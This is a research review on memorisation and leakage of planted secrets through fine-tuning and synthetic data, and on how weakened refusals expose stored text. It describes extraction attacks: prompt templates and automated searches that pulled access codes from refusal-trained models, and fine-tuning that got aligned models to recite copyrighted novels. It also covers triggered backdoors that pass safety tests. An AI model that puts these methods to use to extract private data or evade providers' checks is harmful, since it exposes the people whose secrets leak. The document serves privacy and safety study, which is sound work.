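The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B for one epoch on about 466,000 training rows based on emails from the energy company Enron, which became public during a federal investigation. To make the canaries, they asked a version of Gemma to write realistic internal emails for an energy company, with some unusual details, at temperatures from 0.8 to 3. Raising the temperature evens out the probabilities, so a token that is ten times as probable as another at temperature 1 is only about three times as probable at temperature 2. At 0.8, the model wrote plausible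 notes on topics such as a delayed propane delivery. At 2, a typical email started normally and then became nonsense, and at 3 little beyond the subject line made sense.

For each type of canary, the researchers planted 3,000 and kept another 3,000 out of training for comparison. They then generated 100,000 synthetic emails and used them to fine-tune a fresh copy of Gemma 3 12B for five epochs. Each canary's score was the increase in its log probability:

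$$s(c) = \log p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(c) - \log p_{\text{original}}(c)$$

If the second model raised the probability of planted canaries more than that of unseen canaries, information about the planted ones must have passed through the synthetic emails. The table shows the percentage of planted canaries the test detected when it wrongly flagged 1% of unseen ones.

| Type of canary | 3 copies | 10 copies |
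|---|---|---|
| Real Enron emails | Not tested | 12.3 |
| Generated at temperature 0.8 | 2.8 | 17.2 |
| Generated at temperature 2 | 2.4 | 32.7 |
| Generated at temperature 3 | 1.8 | 24.3 |
| Familiar opening, unusual ending | 2.1 | 17.2 |
| Random tokens | Not tested | 2.4 |

Canaries copied ten times left a clear trace in the second model, while those copied three times left very little. A version of the word-pair test found only 1.2% to 1.8% of the canaries with ten copies, hardly better than chance. This version was weaker than the original because it did not use comparison models. Still, Mitchell and colleagues have a reasonable explanation for the gap: a canary slightly changes the likely words and topics across many emails, and a second language model can add up changes too small to show in counts of word pairs.

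High-temperature canaries gave strong results despite the earlier finding that very unusual canaries leave little trace. The examples in the paper suggest that many high-temperature canaries start like an ordinary email and become strange later, so they may have worked for the same reason as the canaries with familiar openings. Random tokens, which have no familiar opening, left the least trace.

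The researchers also tried to recover text by giving the second model the first 50 tokens of a canary and having it write the next ten at temperature 0. They counted endings within five edits of the correct text as successes. The model completed significantly more planted canaries than unseen ones, and the canaries generated at temperature 0.8 were the easiest to complete. So wording from the first model's training data can reach the output of a model trained only on synthetic text. However, these endings were mostly plausible business prose, and a password recovered with a few errors would be useless even though the test would count it as a success.

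The paper's pseudocode lists the canaries among the inputs to the second round of training, but according to the text, the second model trained only on synthetic emails. If the pseudocode were right, the experiment would not show whether synthetic text carries secrets. The pseudocode is probably wrong, because a model trained directly on the canaries should have been much better at recognising them.

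The experiment's design also favoured reproduction of the canaries. Together, the canaries, each repeated ten times, made up 6.4% of the training data. If the first model kept to that proportion, about 6,400 of the 100,000 emails it generated would have resembled canaries, or roughly two for every canary planted. Unlike secrets in ordinary emails, every canary also had the subject line "0", so once the model had written that, a canary would have been a likely continuation.

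### How much more the first model reveals

Mitchell and colleagues could perfectly separate planted canaries from unseen ones for the highest-temperature types when they had access to the first model. They were much less accurate when they tested the second model, for every type with ten copies. Keeping the first model private and releasing only its text therefore offers substantial protection, at least with 100,000 synthetic emails. They did not vary that number, and a larger release could carry more information about each canary.

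Membership tests on the first model worked best for canaries generated at high temperatures, which produce more unusual text. But the model most often completed canaries generated at temperatures of 0.8 to 1.5.

To study LoRA rank, the team switched to Gemma 3 1B and tested only the fine-tuned model, not its synthetic output. At rank 4, canaries generated at temperatures of 0.8 and 1 were easiest to detect. The most detectable canaries were those generated at a temperature of 1.5 at rank 16 and 2 at rank 64. With full fine-tuning and ten copies, even random tokens were perfectly detectable. A low rank seems to limit how much very unpredictable text a model can store, but to give much less protection to text that resembles what the model already writes. A password inside a normal sentence falls between these two kinds of text.

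### Exact secrets in the second model's output

Liu and colleagues came closest to addressing what a clinic or company would want to know, which is whether the final model can reveal a particular name or password from the private data. In their method, a small Qwen model trains on private pairs of programming instructions and code, then writes new code. Llama 3.1 70B writes an instruction for each new piece. Filters remove about 40% of the results because the code does not run or does not match its instruction, and a larger model trains on the rest.

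The researchers planted five invented secrets: an email address, a name, an IP address, a password and a username. They put each secret in the instruction, the code or both, and included 5, 10 or 100 copies. They then prompted the final model with the first lines of many functions and searched its output for exact matches. A secret counted as leaked if it appeared at least once.

For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger models directly on the private pairs. The table gives the number of leaks out of 20 (five secrets in each of four models), all without differential privacy.

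| Location of the secret | Direct, 5 copies | Direct, 10 copies | Direct, 100 copies | Through synthetic code, 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and code | 3 | 11 | 17 | 4 |
| Code only | 2 | 13 | 15 | 2 |
| Instruction only | 0 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

Training on synthetic code produced 7 of 60 possible leaks, compared with 39 of 60 for direct training. Each of the four larger models output at least one exact secret. Liu and colleagues did not report searching the synthetic code for the secrets, so their presence there is an inference, but it is hard to see how else the models could have learned an invented password.

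The models may have guessed some of the secrets rather than recalled them. The planted IP address began with 10.0.0, as many addresses in example code do, and the paper did not test a model that had never trained on the data. However, when the small model trained with differential privacy, none of the secrets appeared in the final output, even with 100 copies. If the larger models could easily guess the secrets, some should have appeared in that output too. The numbers are small, and the paper reports no repeat runs for these tests.

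Direct training leaked secrets about as often when they were in both the instructions and the code as when they were only in the code. This seems to conflict with the OpenAI experiments, in which models hardly memorised codes they could copy from the prompt. As with the hospital reports, the loss may have covered the prompts too. That could help explain both the apparent conflict and how models learned secrets that occurred only in instructions. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that instructions affect the output mainly through the model's attention to them, but did not test the two explanations against each other.

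Differential privacy in the first round of training also protects the second model, by the post-processing property, provided that no later step uses the private data. Liu and colleagues saw no leaks with $\varepsilon$ at 1, 4 or 10. For secrets with 100 copies, this is better protection than the formal guarantee ensures.

They also ran a membership test on the final models, but its results are harder to interpret. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the test detected 2.6% of the training examples in one model and 3.7% in another. Random guessing would have found 10%, so the examples used in training probably differed from those left out in some way the test did not account for.

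An earlier version of the method, PrivCode, shows how a secret can get past differential privacy. It used the same kind of protected training but reused the original instructions to generate the synthetic code, on the assumption that they were public. With 100 copies, five of 20 secrets leaked when placed in both the instruction and the code, three when only in the instruction, and none when only in the code. A secret in an instruction could leak without the first model memorising it, because the developer supplied the instruction again when generating the data.

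## Whether weaker refusals make secrets easier to obtain

A model that refuses less often can disclose more of what it has memorised, but not secrets it never learned. How much this matters in practice is less certain. A search found no experiment that varied permissive data, the data mix and the learning rate and measured both refusals and canary recall, though it could have missed one. The nearest evidence comes from models trained to refuse to reveal secrets already planted in them, models that no longer handled private information appropriately, and aligned models that reproduced books after fine-tuning.

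### Storing a secret and disclosing it

The table shows the four combinations of storage and refusal.

| | Model refuses to disclose secrets | Model no longer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Secret stored | Usually no leak, though some prompts may get past the refusal | Leaks if the prompt is enough to retrieve the secret |
| Secret not stored | No leak | No leak, though the model may invent a secret |

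Let $a$ be the probability that the model attempts an answer, and $r$ the probability that an attempted answer contains the true secret. Then

$$\Pr(\text{leak}) = a \times r$$

Weaker refusals raise $a$, the share of requests the model answers. As an invented example, suppose a model answers 5% of requests for a four-digit code before fine-tuning and 80% afterwards. If it has memorised the code and 90% of its answers are correct, the share of requests that reveal the code rises from 4.5% to 72%. If it has never seen the code, each answer is a guess with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being correct, and the share rises from 0.0005% to 0.008%.

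The second case stays harmless because the code had no effect on the weights. The model's output therefore can't depend on the code, and removing its refusals only makes it guess more often. If the secret is longer, those guesses are almost certain to fail.

However, the same fine-tuning run can change both $a$ and $r$. If the training data contain secrets as well as permissive examples, the model may learn the secrets while it loses its refusals. A high learning rate can also make both problems worse. A developer who sees refusals fall and leaks rise in the same run therefore can't conclude that one caused the other.

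Fine-tuning might also make a stored secret easier to retrieve, which would raise $r$ even if the new training data did not contain the secret. This doesn't contradict the table, because the model would need to have stored the secret before fine-tuning, but it would mean that refusals were not the only thing keeping the model from revealing it.

### Measuring both in one experiment

Exposure helps to distinguish weaker refusals from easier recall because it does not depend on the model agreeing to answer. If extraction rose after training on permissive examples but exposure did not change, the model would probably just be refusing less. If both rose, the stored secret would have become easier to retrieve.

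A clean experiment would first plant secrets in one model, then fine-tune some copies of it on permissive examples and others on ordinary ones, with no secrets in either set. Both groups would need the same number of updates at the same learning rate. Testers would also need to keep the secrets out of their prompts, since Schwarzschild and colleagues found that a model can perfectly copy a code from its prompt that it can hardly recall from memory.

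*Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (2026) comes closest to this design, although its aim is to remove private facts from a model while preserving its refusals. The model is trained on invented personal profiles, then on refusals of questions about the same people. A second copy is not trained on the profiles but gets the same refusal training, with the same random seed and order of examples, so any difference between the two must come from the profiles.

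The study measures memory with an AUC based on how often the true secret ranks above decoys. It also treats scores below 0.5 as a sign of memory. A model that ranks the true secret above only 30% of decoys still reveals it, because a tester can reverse the ranking and get 70%.

For refusals, the study uses a margin,

$$m = \log p(\text{refuse} \mid \text{prompt}) - \log p(\text{comply} \mid \text{prompt})$$

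which is positive when the model favours a refusal. At a margin of 3, the refusal is about 20 times as probable as the compliant answer. The study keeps only edits that bring the ranking score down to 0.60 or less while the model still prefers to refuse at least 99% of the time. It therefore tests whether memory can fall while refusals last, and the question here is whether recall rises when refusals fail. It doesn't appear to vary permissive data, the data mix or the learning rate.

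Even with both measurements, the result can depend on the choice of test. *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (2026) describes three cases in which reasonable tests gave different results about whether a fine-tuned model had memorised a canary. In one, the test checked only a limited stretch of text and missed evidence outside it. A test with the same flaw could also miss a memory that fine-tuning had restored.

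### Refusals trained over a planted secret

In *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) of the University of Zurich examined what happens when a model is trained on a secret and also trained to withhold it. They gave invented projects 16-character access codes and used LoRA to train models on the codes and on refusals at the same time. Each character was one of 24 capital letters or eight digits, giving $32^{16} = 2^{80}$ possible codes, too many for a model to plausibly output a correct one by guessing.

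The researchers defined five levels of training. Level 0 taught the codes but no refusals. Level 1 added refusals of direct requests for a code, level 2 added refusals of questions about its attributes, and level 3 added refusals of requests for an encoded version. Level 4 added refusal training for harmless requests on related subjects.

The most thorough test used prompts with eight options for each of four parts: the role given to the model, the request, the output format and the pressure in the surrounding story. This produced $8^4 = 4{,}096$ prompts for each code. The test ran all of them at temperature 0 on Qwen3 8B and 32B models at levels 2, 3 and 4. Each of these six versions had eight codes, which made 48 pairs of a code and a model. An answer counted as a leak only if it contained the whole code, possibly with added punctuation or in one common encoding.

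In 30 of the 48 pairs, at least one prompt extracted the code. The same prompts extracted no codes from the original Qwen models, which had not been trained on them. So refusal training often left a stored secret open to at least one prompt, even though the prompts came from a fairly simple set of templates.

Leaks were rare among the prompts. Only 2,485 of the 196,608 answers contained a code, or about 1.3%, which makes a small test unreliable. If $w$ of the $N$ prompts leak and a tester tries $B$ of them at random, the chance of missing every leak is

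$$\binom{N-w}{B} \bigg/ \binom{N}{B}$$

A tester who tries 256 of the 4,096 prompts has a 94% chance of missing the leak if only one prompt leaks, and about a 64% chance if seven do. The chance of missing every leak averaged 41% across the 30 leaking pairs. Most of that came from 13 pairs in which seven or fewer prompts leaked. A tester would need to try 3,892 prompts to have a 95% chance of finding the only one that leaks.

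Finding no leaks with 256 random prompts is weak evidence that a model will not reveal its secret because, at 95% confidence, as many as 46 of the 4,096 prompts could still elicit it. Choosing prompts that resembled ones that had already worked found many more leaks than random selection in pairs that had already leaked once, but it was no better at finding which pairs leaked at all.

Feng and Stiller also ran an automated search that rewrote and recombined prompts, covering 423 pairs in several model families. On average, the search recovered 18% of the codes within 16 queries and 49% within 256. It scored each answer by how much of the true code it contained, which an outsider could not do. Even so, the complete test included 15 codes that the search failed to recover, and ten of them leaked to at least one prompt in that test.

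In a separate comparison of two sets of starting prompts, the search recovered 33% of codes with one set and 52% with the other. The more successful set included a copy of the code with only its first character changed, so the search may have recovered some of those codes more because of the prompt than because the model had memorized them.

Feng and Stiller also analysed how hard it is to prove that a model won't leak. Anyone can confirm that a prompt leaks by running it, but proving that none does means covering every permitted prompt. They showed that this is computationally hard in the worst case for models in general, though some restricted designs allow a shortcut. Even a complete test applies only to the conditions in which it was run. When they processed the prompts in groups of eight instead of one at a time, 31 pairs leaked instead of 30.

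These tests provide less evidence about the effect of weakening refusals. The complete test left out level 0, so it doesn't show how many leaks the refusal training prevented. Each level was also a separately trained model, and some may have learned the codes better than others. The researchers didn't check whether the 18 pairs without leaks still held the code in memory, so we can't tell whether those models refused successfully or never learned the code properly. The original training settings, including the learning rates, are missing from the records.

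### Losing judgement about private information

In the table, refusing means refusing to disclose secrets. A test of whether a model declines to write malware measures a different behavior, since a model can refuse one kind of request and comply with the other.

*Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) studied contextual privacy, the ability to judge when sharing information is appropriate. A personal assistant may need to know about a user's medical appointment to schedule a meeting, but it shouldn't tell the other attendees the diagnosis. The private information in these tests is in the prompt or in notes from earlier conversations, so the model doesn't have to recall it from its weights.

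The researchers fine-tuned five OpenAI models and Llama 3 8B on 3,000 office tasks, such as scheduling and finding documents. GPT-4o-mini wrote two responses to every task. In the "helpful" version, the assistant looked through whatever emails and files seemed relevant. In the control version, it asked the user before looking. Both versions completed the task, and neither contained an explicit privacy violation.

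They then used PrivacyLens, a set of 493 scenarios in which a model must choose whether to share something. Accuracy fell by an average of 70.2% relative to the original models after training on the helpful version, and by less than 1.5% after training on the control version. A second test, of information remembered from earlier conversations, showed an average drop of 15%. GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses in both versions, so synthetic authorship can't explain the difference in their effects, and the behavior in the examples must have mattered.

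The paper's worst-case figures all show a very large loss, but they are not quite consistent. The paper reports a relative fall of 98.1% for GPT-4o-mini, and elsewhere describes a drop from about 90% accuracy to between 6% and 12%. A 98.1% fall from 90% would leave less than 2%.

More ordinary datasets had smaller effects. The table shows the relative change in PrivacyLens accuracy, so a change of −24.3% would take a model from 90% to about 68%.

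| Training data | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about emotions | −24.3 | −20.4 |
| The same, with users' demographic details added | −33.3 | −22.1 |
| The same, with demographic and financial details | −28.5 | −24.2 |
| Customer support conversations | −17.1 | −18.9 |
| Code that prints its internal variables | −20.2 | −18.8 |

Training on GSM8K maths problems had almost no effect. The code result is the oddest, because the code examples contain no social situations. The researchers suggest that a model trained to print every variable learns to treat anything it is given as fine to share. That is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

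On AgentHarm, a test of harmful requests to AI agents, the scores of the models trained on emotional and customer support conversations changed by at most 2%. A developer who checked only for harmful compliance would have missed the loss of privacy. The protections evidently don't all depend on one mechanism, which is consistent with research that found separate directions even for different kinds of refusal.

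Goel and colleagues looked for the cause inside Llama 3 8B. As Guo's team had done for refusals, they measured the model's preference at each layer, in this case between withholding information and sharing it, averaged over 50 scenarios. The original model showed no clear preference in the early layers and a strong preference for withholding near the end. In the model trained on the helpful responses, the preference stayed near zero for most of the network and then shifted towards sharing.

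They also computed a direction for privacy in both models, using safe and leaky responses. The two directions diverged sharply in layers 25 to 30 and were almost opposite in the last layer, with a cosine similarity of −0.75. A similar direction for common-sense questions hardly changed. As with refusals, the last layer adds little evidence, but the divergence in layers 25 to 30 is better evidence that training changed how the model represented privacy without changing other abilities.

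GPT-4o-mini's relative loss was 65% instead of 98.1% when half of the training examples came from the control version. With the emotional conversations, removing the 10% of examples that pushed hardest against the privacy direction cut the loss from 24.3% to 14.9%. Putting up to 256 examples of the helpful behavior in the prompt, without training, had no significant effect, so the loss seems to require a change to the weights.

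Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, found that advice can also become unsafe when a model applies it in a different setting. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 questions and answers, written by GPT-5.6 Sol, in which keeping or sharing data is good practice, such as preserving research data so that others can repeat a study. They then asked the models about cases that call for more caution, such as an app's records of its users. The table shows the percentage of answers that a judge model rated as seriously misaligned.

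| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 1.0 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.2 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.4 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 28.2 |

The damage was mostly limited to privacy, since scores on three broader alignment tests hardly changed after the privacy training. But training the smaller Llama on descriptions of physically risky behavior also raised its privacy failure rate to 13.0%.

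Adding general safety examples did not reliably help, even when they outnumbered task examples four to one, but adding examples from the affected subject did. Bakman and colleagues traced the problem to the original models' internal representations, which were similar for questions about research data and questions about users' data, so training on one kind also shifted the other. Rewording the test questions reduced the failures but didn't eliminate them.

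The researchers wrote the test questions to resemble the training questions and then made them harder, so these rates are not estimates for everyday use. The failures are also bad recommendations about data, not disclosures of anyone's information. Neither this study nor *Privacy Collapse* measures recall of secrets from training. They show that a model can start to handle information it has been given carelessly while still refusing harmful requests. If such a model had also memorised a customer's phone number, it might be more likely to reveal it without being asked, but neither study tested this by planting one.

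### Books that models had already memorised

The clearest case of fine-tuning that brings out text a model had already memorized involves novels. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026; a different team from the one behind *PrivCode++*) trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages. These models refuse to recite long extracts from copyrighted books when a user asks directly.

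The researchers cut books into passages of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarise each in about half the length. They fine-tuned the models on the summaries paired with the original passages, then gave them summaries from 81 other books by 47 authors. The models wrote 100 versions of every passage. Because the test books were not in the fine-tuning data, any long passage that a model reproduced word for word must have come from its earlier training.

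Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o followed the summaries but wrote its own prose, and its longest exact match with any book was 26 words. After fine-tuning, the longest match from any of the models was over 460 words. Training only on novels by Haruki Murakami led the models to reproduce text by more than 30 unrelated authors, so they weren't simply imitating one writer's style.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had answered the summary prompts in different words rather than refusing them. Fine-tuning therefore changed the kind of answer it gave more than how often it answered, and measuring the refusal rate would not have revealed the change.

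Meta published Llama 3.1 405B both before and after instruction tuning, which allowed a more direct look at how alignment affects memory. The team measured coverage, the percentage of a book's words that appeared in matches of five or more words. Coverage reached 92.0% in the pretrained model, with one match of 2,680 words. It was between 10.5% and 24.5% in the instruction-tuned version, and between 49.7% and 80.3% after that version was fine-tuned on Murakami's novels. The novels couldn't have taught the model the text of other writers' books, so the instruction-tuned version must still have stored much of it. This puts the model in the top row of the table.

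### How much of the book recall was real

Coverage is a poor measure of how much a model has memorised. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) argues that a five-word match is too short to be evidence of memorisation. Extraction researchers usually require 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because a capable model can write a phrase like "two cups on the table" without having memorised it. Coverage also pools matches from all 100 versions, which together contain about 100 times as much text as the book.

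Another problem is that the summaries supply names, events and some of the original wording in the original order. The team discounted any run of five words that also appeared in the prompt, but a model could still assemble a matching sentence from words scattered through the summary. For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the reported coverage was between 20% and 51%, yet no single answer matched its passage for more than 20 words.

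A later version of the paper reports that when models trained on Murakami were tested on other authors, 76.6% of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in matches of 50 or more. With an average coverage of 48.5%, the long matches amount to roughly 3% of a book. The share was far higher for some books. In GPT-4o's answers, matches of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, which neither chance nor a helpful summary could explain.

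The later version also estimates how much coverage arises by chance. Comparing a book with answers written for an unrelated book gave an average coverage of 11.1%. Those answers were based on the unrelated book's summaries, so the comparison doesn't test whether a book's own summaries reveal its wording. The team found almost no correlation between a summary's overlap with its passage and the longest match that a model produced. This suggests that the summaries don't explain the long matches, but it is weak evidence about the short ones, which make up most of the coverage. Cooper proposes repeating the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained, which would be a better control.

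Cooper doesn't dispute the general idea. A team that included Cooper had earlier fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's service to disrupt its alignment so that it would reveal what it had memorised. The fine-tuned model output pieces of *New York Times* articles, by the stricter 50-token standard. This is some of the most direct evidence that weaker alignment can expose stored text, although articles and novels are far longer than an access code and may have appeared in the pretraining data many times.

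### Why synthetic stories uncovered less

Liu and colleagues also replaced the novels in the fine-tuning data with Virginia Woolf's, which are out of copyright, or with short stories written by a language model. They tested both on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Fine-tuning on Woolf's novels extracted about as much text as fine-tuning on Murakami's. Fine-tuning on the synthetic stories extracted much less, which the paper describes as almost no extraction.

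Cooper read the figures for the synthetic stories from the paper's own chart.

| Model | Coverage after synthetic stories (%) | Longest match in one answer (words) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.4 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.2 | 64 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 20.3 | 90 |

GPT-4o's coverage rose from 6.3% before fine-tuning to 19.4% after, while its longest match stayed at 18 words. "Almost none" is a fair description of how many long passages GPT-4o produced, but Gemini and DeepSeek each produced some long enough to count as real extraction. Cooper points out that 19.4% coverage can't be treated as almost nothing in this experiment and as a fifth of a memorised book in another.

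Both kinds of training taught the models to expand a summary, so learning that task can't account for all the recall that followed training on novels. Liu and colleagues think the novels worked because the models had already seen them in pretraining, and training on familiar text restored access to other text stored at the same time. If they are right, fine-tuning both makes memories easier to retrieve and makes the model readier to recite them.

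The experiment can't confirm that account, because the synthetic stories differed from the novels in more than familiarity. They were short stories from the SimpleStories collection, and training on literary prose may make a model better at writing like a published novelist. A fairer comparison would use literary fiction written by people and published after the models' training ended, alongside synthetic fiction in an equally rich style. If training on unfamiliar human novels uncovered as much as training on Woolf's did, familiarity would not be the cause.

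The results also don't establish that fine-tuning on synthetic text keeps secrets safe, because the test covered only one synthetic dataset and one famous book. Across the main experiment, models recalled books more fully the more popular they were (the rank correlation between coverage and number of Goodreads ratings was 0.70), whereas a private code may occur only once or twice in the training data. Synthetic text can also contain secrets of its own or teach a model to overshare, as the "helpful" office tasks did.

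Liu and colleagues cite *Privacy Collapse* as evidence of a similar effect, but the models in that paper disclosed details that were already in their context. The closest match for a secret held only in the weights is the instruction-tuned Llama, which had memorized the books and reproduced much more of them after fine-tuning. Repeating that experiment with planted codes, and measuring their exposure before and after fine-tuning, would show whether the same thing happens to a secret that appeared only a few times in training.

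## How far the experiments apply to models in ordinary use

Most experiments on lost refusals, and nearly all of those with planted secrets, used models whose weights anyone can download. The researchers trained and tested the models themselves, so no provider screened the data or the result. A company that fine-tunes through a hosted service has fewer models to choose from, and the provider may check both its data and the finished model before allowing their use. The laboratory effects probably occur in the same direction in such products, because several also appeared in models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, but their size there is much less certain.

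### Hosted services in October 2026

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide lists three models that customers can fine-tune: the April 2025 versions of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. OpenAI is closing the service. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI stopped accepting new customers on May 7, 2026, and existing customers can't start new training after January 6, 2027. Fine-tuned models remain available until OpenAI retires their base models. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo are due to shut down on October 23, 2026, after which no one outside OpenAI will be able to repeat the 2023 tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

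Customers of this service can't fine-tune OpenAI's newest models, so it matters less that the experiments used older ones such as GPT-4.1 mini.

OpenAI tests a fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm and advice on illegal acts, and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail. Two categories cover "sensitive" data, which OpenAI's guide defines only as data that violates the company's policies. The guide doesn't mention a test of whether the model can reproduce its training examples. It advises customers to run their own evaluations, but OpenAI's evaluation platform is due to close on November 30, 2026.

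Microsoft offers OpenAI models for fine-tuning through its Azure cloud service. As of November 2025, Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* described checks before and after training. Microsoft screens the training file for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds material above a set severity. After training, it tests the model for the same four kinds of harm in simulated conversations, and a model that gives too many harmful answers can't be deployed. Customers can't change these thresholds. Microsoft also filters the prompts and answers of deployed models by default, but customers can adjust those filters.

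Google Cloud lets customers fine-tune models including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to a summary of Google's documentation in StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026). The software company Tessl reports that businesses can also still fine-tune Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* presents evaluation after training as optional, which leaves open whether Google also runs compulsory safety tests. Google Cloud suggests turning off a fine-tuned model's reasoning step, or setting it as low as possible, because the training omits it, so experiments on models that answer without reasoning are still relevant.

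### What the providers' checks cover

Qi and colleagues found that fraud and malware were among the subjects on which refusals were weakest after training on harmless data. Azure's four categories include neither, so a model could lose those refusals and still pass. OpenAI's list is broader and would be more likely to catch the change.

Screening the training data helps most when the data are visibly harmful. A filter would find nothing harmful in a file of recipes, so only a test of the finished model could catch any loss of refusals the file causes. Deliberate attacks are even harder to detect. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that an attacker can use innocent-looking data to produce a model that behaves well in tests but misbehaves when a prompt contains a trigger known to the attacker.

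Some failures have appeared in models trained through OpenAI's service. Goel's GPT-4o-mini became worse at handling private information, and Liu's GPT-4o recited novels. The researchers could query both models, so the models must have passed whatever checks applied at the time. Neither failure clearly belongs to one of the 13 categories. In contrast, Fraser and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini became less compliant with harmful requests. OpenAI's safeguards may protect refusals better than they protect privacy, though three studies are weak evidence for that.

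OpenAI's fine-tuning service offered weaker protection in 2023. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024), Stanford HAI's policy brief on Qi's study, reports that ten openly harmful examples were enough to override many of the safeguards in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-Chat. The brief concludes that closed models that customers can fine-tune are much closer in risk to open models than policy debates had assumed. OpenAI's current test should block many models damaged in this way, so the brief may now overstate how close the risks are when the training data is openly harmful.

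Customers' accounts suggest that the checks are also somewhat erratic. A developer reported in *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that the service had rejected a training file as unsafe although OpenAI's moderation model flagged nothing in it. Another developer reported in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* that one model had passed the safety test but a second, trained later with the same data and random seed, had failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had since released an update to prevent this. Nobody has verified either account, but if they are accurate, passing depends partly on when the customer submits the job.

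The experiments by Schaffelder and Gatt, Vishnubhotla, Kim, and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado all used open weights and so bypassed these checks, as did the canary experiments by Schwarzschild, Noor, Szep and Mitchell. A company that downloads an open model and trains it on its own machines also bypasses them, so the experiments are fairly realistic for that company. If OpenAI's customers move to open models when its service closes, the same will be true of more products.

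### An ordinary job beside a typical experiment

Providers publish little about their customers' training jobs, so the middle column of this table is partly a judgement.

| | Typical experiment | Ordinary product | Likely effect on the laboratory result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Open, 1 to 14 billion parameters | Anything from a small open model to GPT-4.1 or Gemini | Unclear |
| Training method | LoRA or full fine-tuning | Either | Small, if the learning rate suits the method |
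| Training examples | Often thousands | Sometimes only 50 to 500 | Unclear |
| Settings | Fixed in advance, or varied to study their effect | Default settings, or those that give the best task results | Exaggerates risk if the settings are harsh |
| Copies of a secret | 1 to several hundred | Often one, but more for account numbers and email signatures | Exaggerates risk to rare secrets |
| Openly harmful examples | From none to the whole set | Usually few or none | Exaggerates risk where there are many |
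| People who can query it | Researchers, often with access to token probabilities | A few employees or the whole public, usually seeing only text | Depends on the product |

LoRA and synthetic data are both common in commercial fine-tuning. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* offers LoRA and full fine-tuning, and lets customers train a small model on a larger one's answers. OpenAI recommends a similar way of producing training data.

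Recommended dataset sizes are far below those in most of the experiments. OpenAI suggests starting with 50 good examples, and Google Cloud's *Tuning API* recommends at least 100 to 500. A small file does not necessarily protect its contents, because each example can have more influence on the weights. OpenAI illustrates its guide with a job that trains on ten examples for ten epochs with a batch size of one. If one of those examples contained a password, the model would train on it ten times, each time as the only example in the batch. In the email experiments at OpenAI, Qwen3 1.7B memorised redacted codes after 16 appearances in batches of 64. The two jobs can't be compared directly because their learning rates may be very different, but a secret that occurs only once in a customer's file may affect the weights more than a canary that appears only once in training.

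### Failures mixed into real training data

Many experiments use training sets made entirely of one kind of example, while real training sets usually mix many kinds. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested whether flawed examples still matter when they make up only part of an otherwise ordinary dataset. They took samples from two public collections, Dolci and UltraChat, and added flawed examples as 0%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the data. The examples added to UltraChat showed sycophancy, in which the assistant agrees with a user who is wrong, and those added to Dolci showed invented facts or unjustified confidence.

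Each training set had 1,000 examples. The open models trained on them for three epochs, using LoRA, a learning rate of 0.0001 and batches of 32, which comes to about 94 updates. OpenAI's service determined most of the settings for its models.

The researchers then tested for 16 kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with dangerous requests. For each kind, they wrote 200 multiple-choice questions with one misaligned answer and put each question to the model 20 times. Let $\Delta$ be the rise in the share of misaligned answers after fine-tuning. A rise counted as a failure only if it was statistically significant and

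$$\Delta > \hat{\mu} + K\hat{\sigma}$$

where $\hat{\mu}$ and $\hat{\sigma}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the same model's changes after training on six harmless datasets. They chose $K$ for each model so that the rule would rarely flag harmless training. If harmless training typically raised a model's score by 0.5 points with a standard deviation of 0.4, and $K$ were 2, only a rise above 1.3 points would count.

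On UltraChat, the share of results that counted as failures rose only slightly as sycophantic examples went from none to half of the data. A small share of flawed examples may cause most of the failures, or ordinary UltraChat conversations may cause many of them by themselves. The yes-or-no measure could also hide an increase, because it counts a failure once however severe it becomes. Across the whole test set, 95 of 426 combinations of model, dataset and type of failure counted as failures, but only 81 would have if the researchers had required a rise of at least two percentage points.

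Some evidence suggests that ordinary conversations contribute to misaligned answers. The unmodified UltraChat sample passed OpenAI's filter for training data, yet removing examples that a forecasting system had flagged reduced misaligned answers in all four models tested. Oddly, removing a random half of the data made three of the four models worse than the other methods did. When the researchers instead removed as many random examples as the system had flagged, the comparison between random and flagged removal gave mixed results.

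The benefit of removing the flagged examples was also uncertain in open-ended conversations. In an automated audit of GPT-4.1, misaligned behavior rose by 0.09 with those examples removed and by 0.13 with all the data, but the error bars overlapped. The effects therefore seem to persist with realistic data on multiple-choice tests, but it's unclear how much a user would notice.

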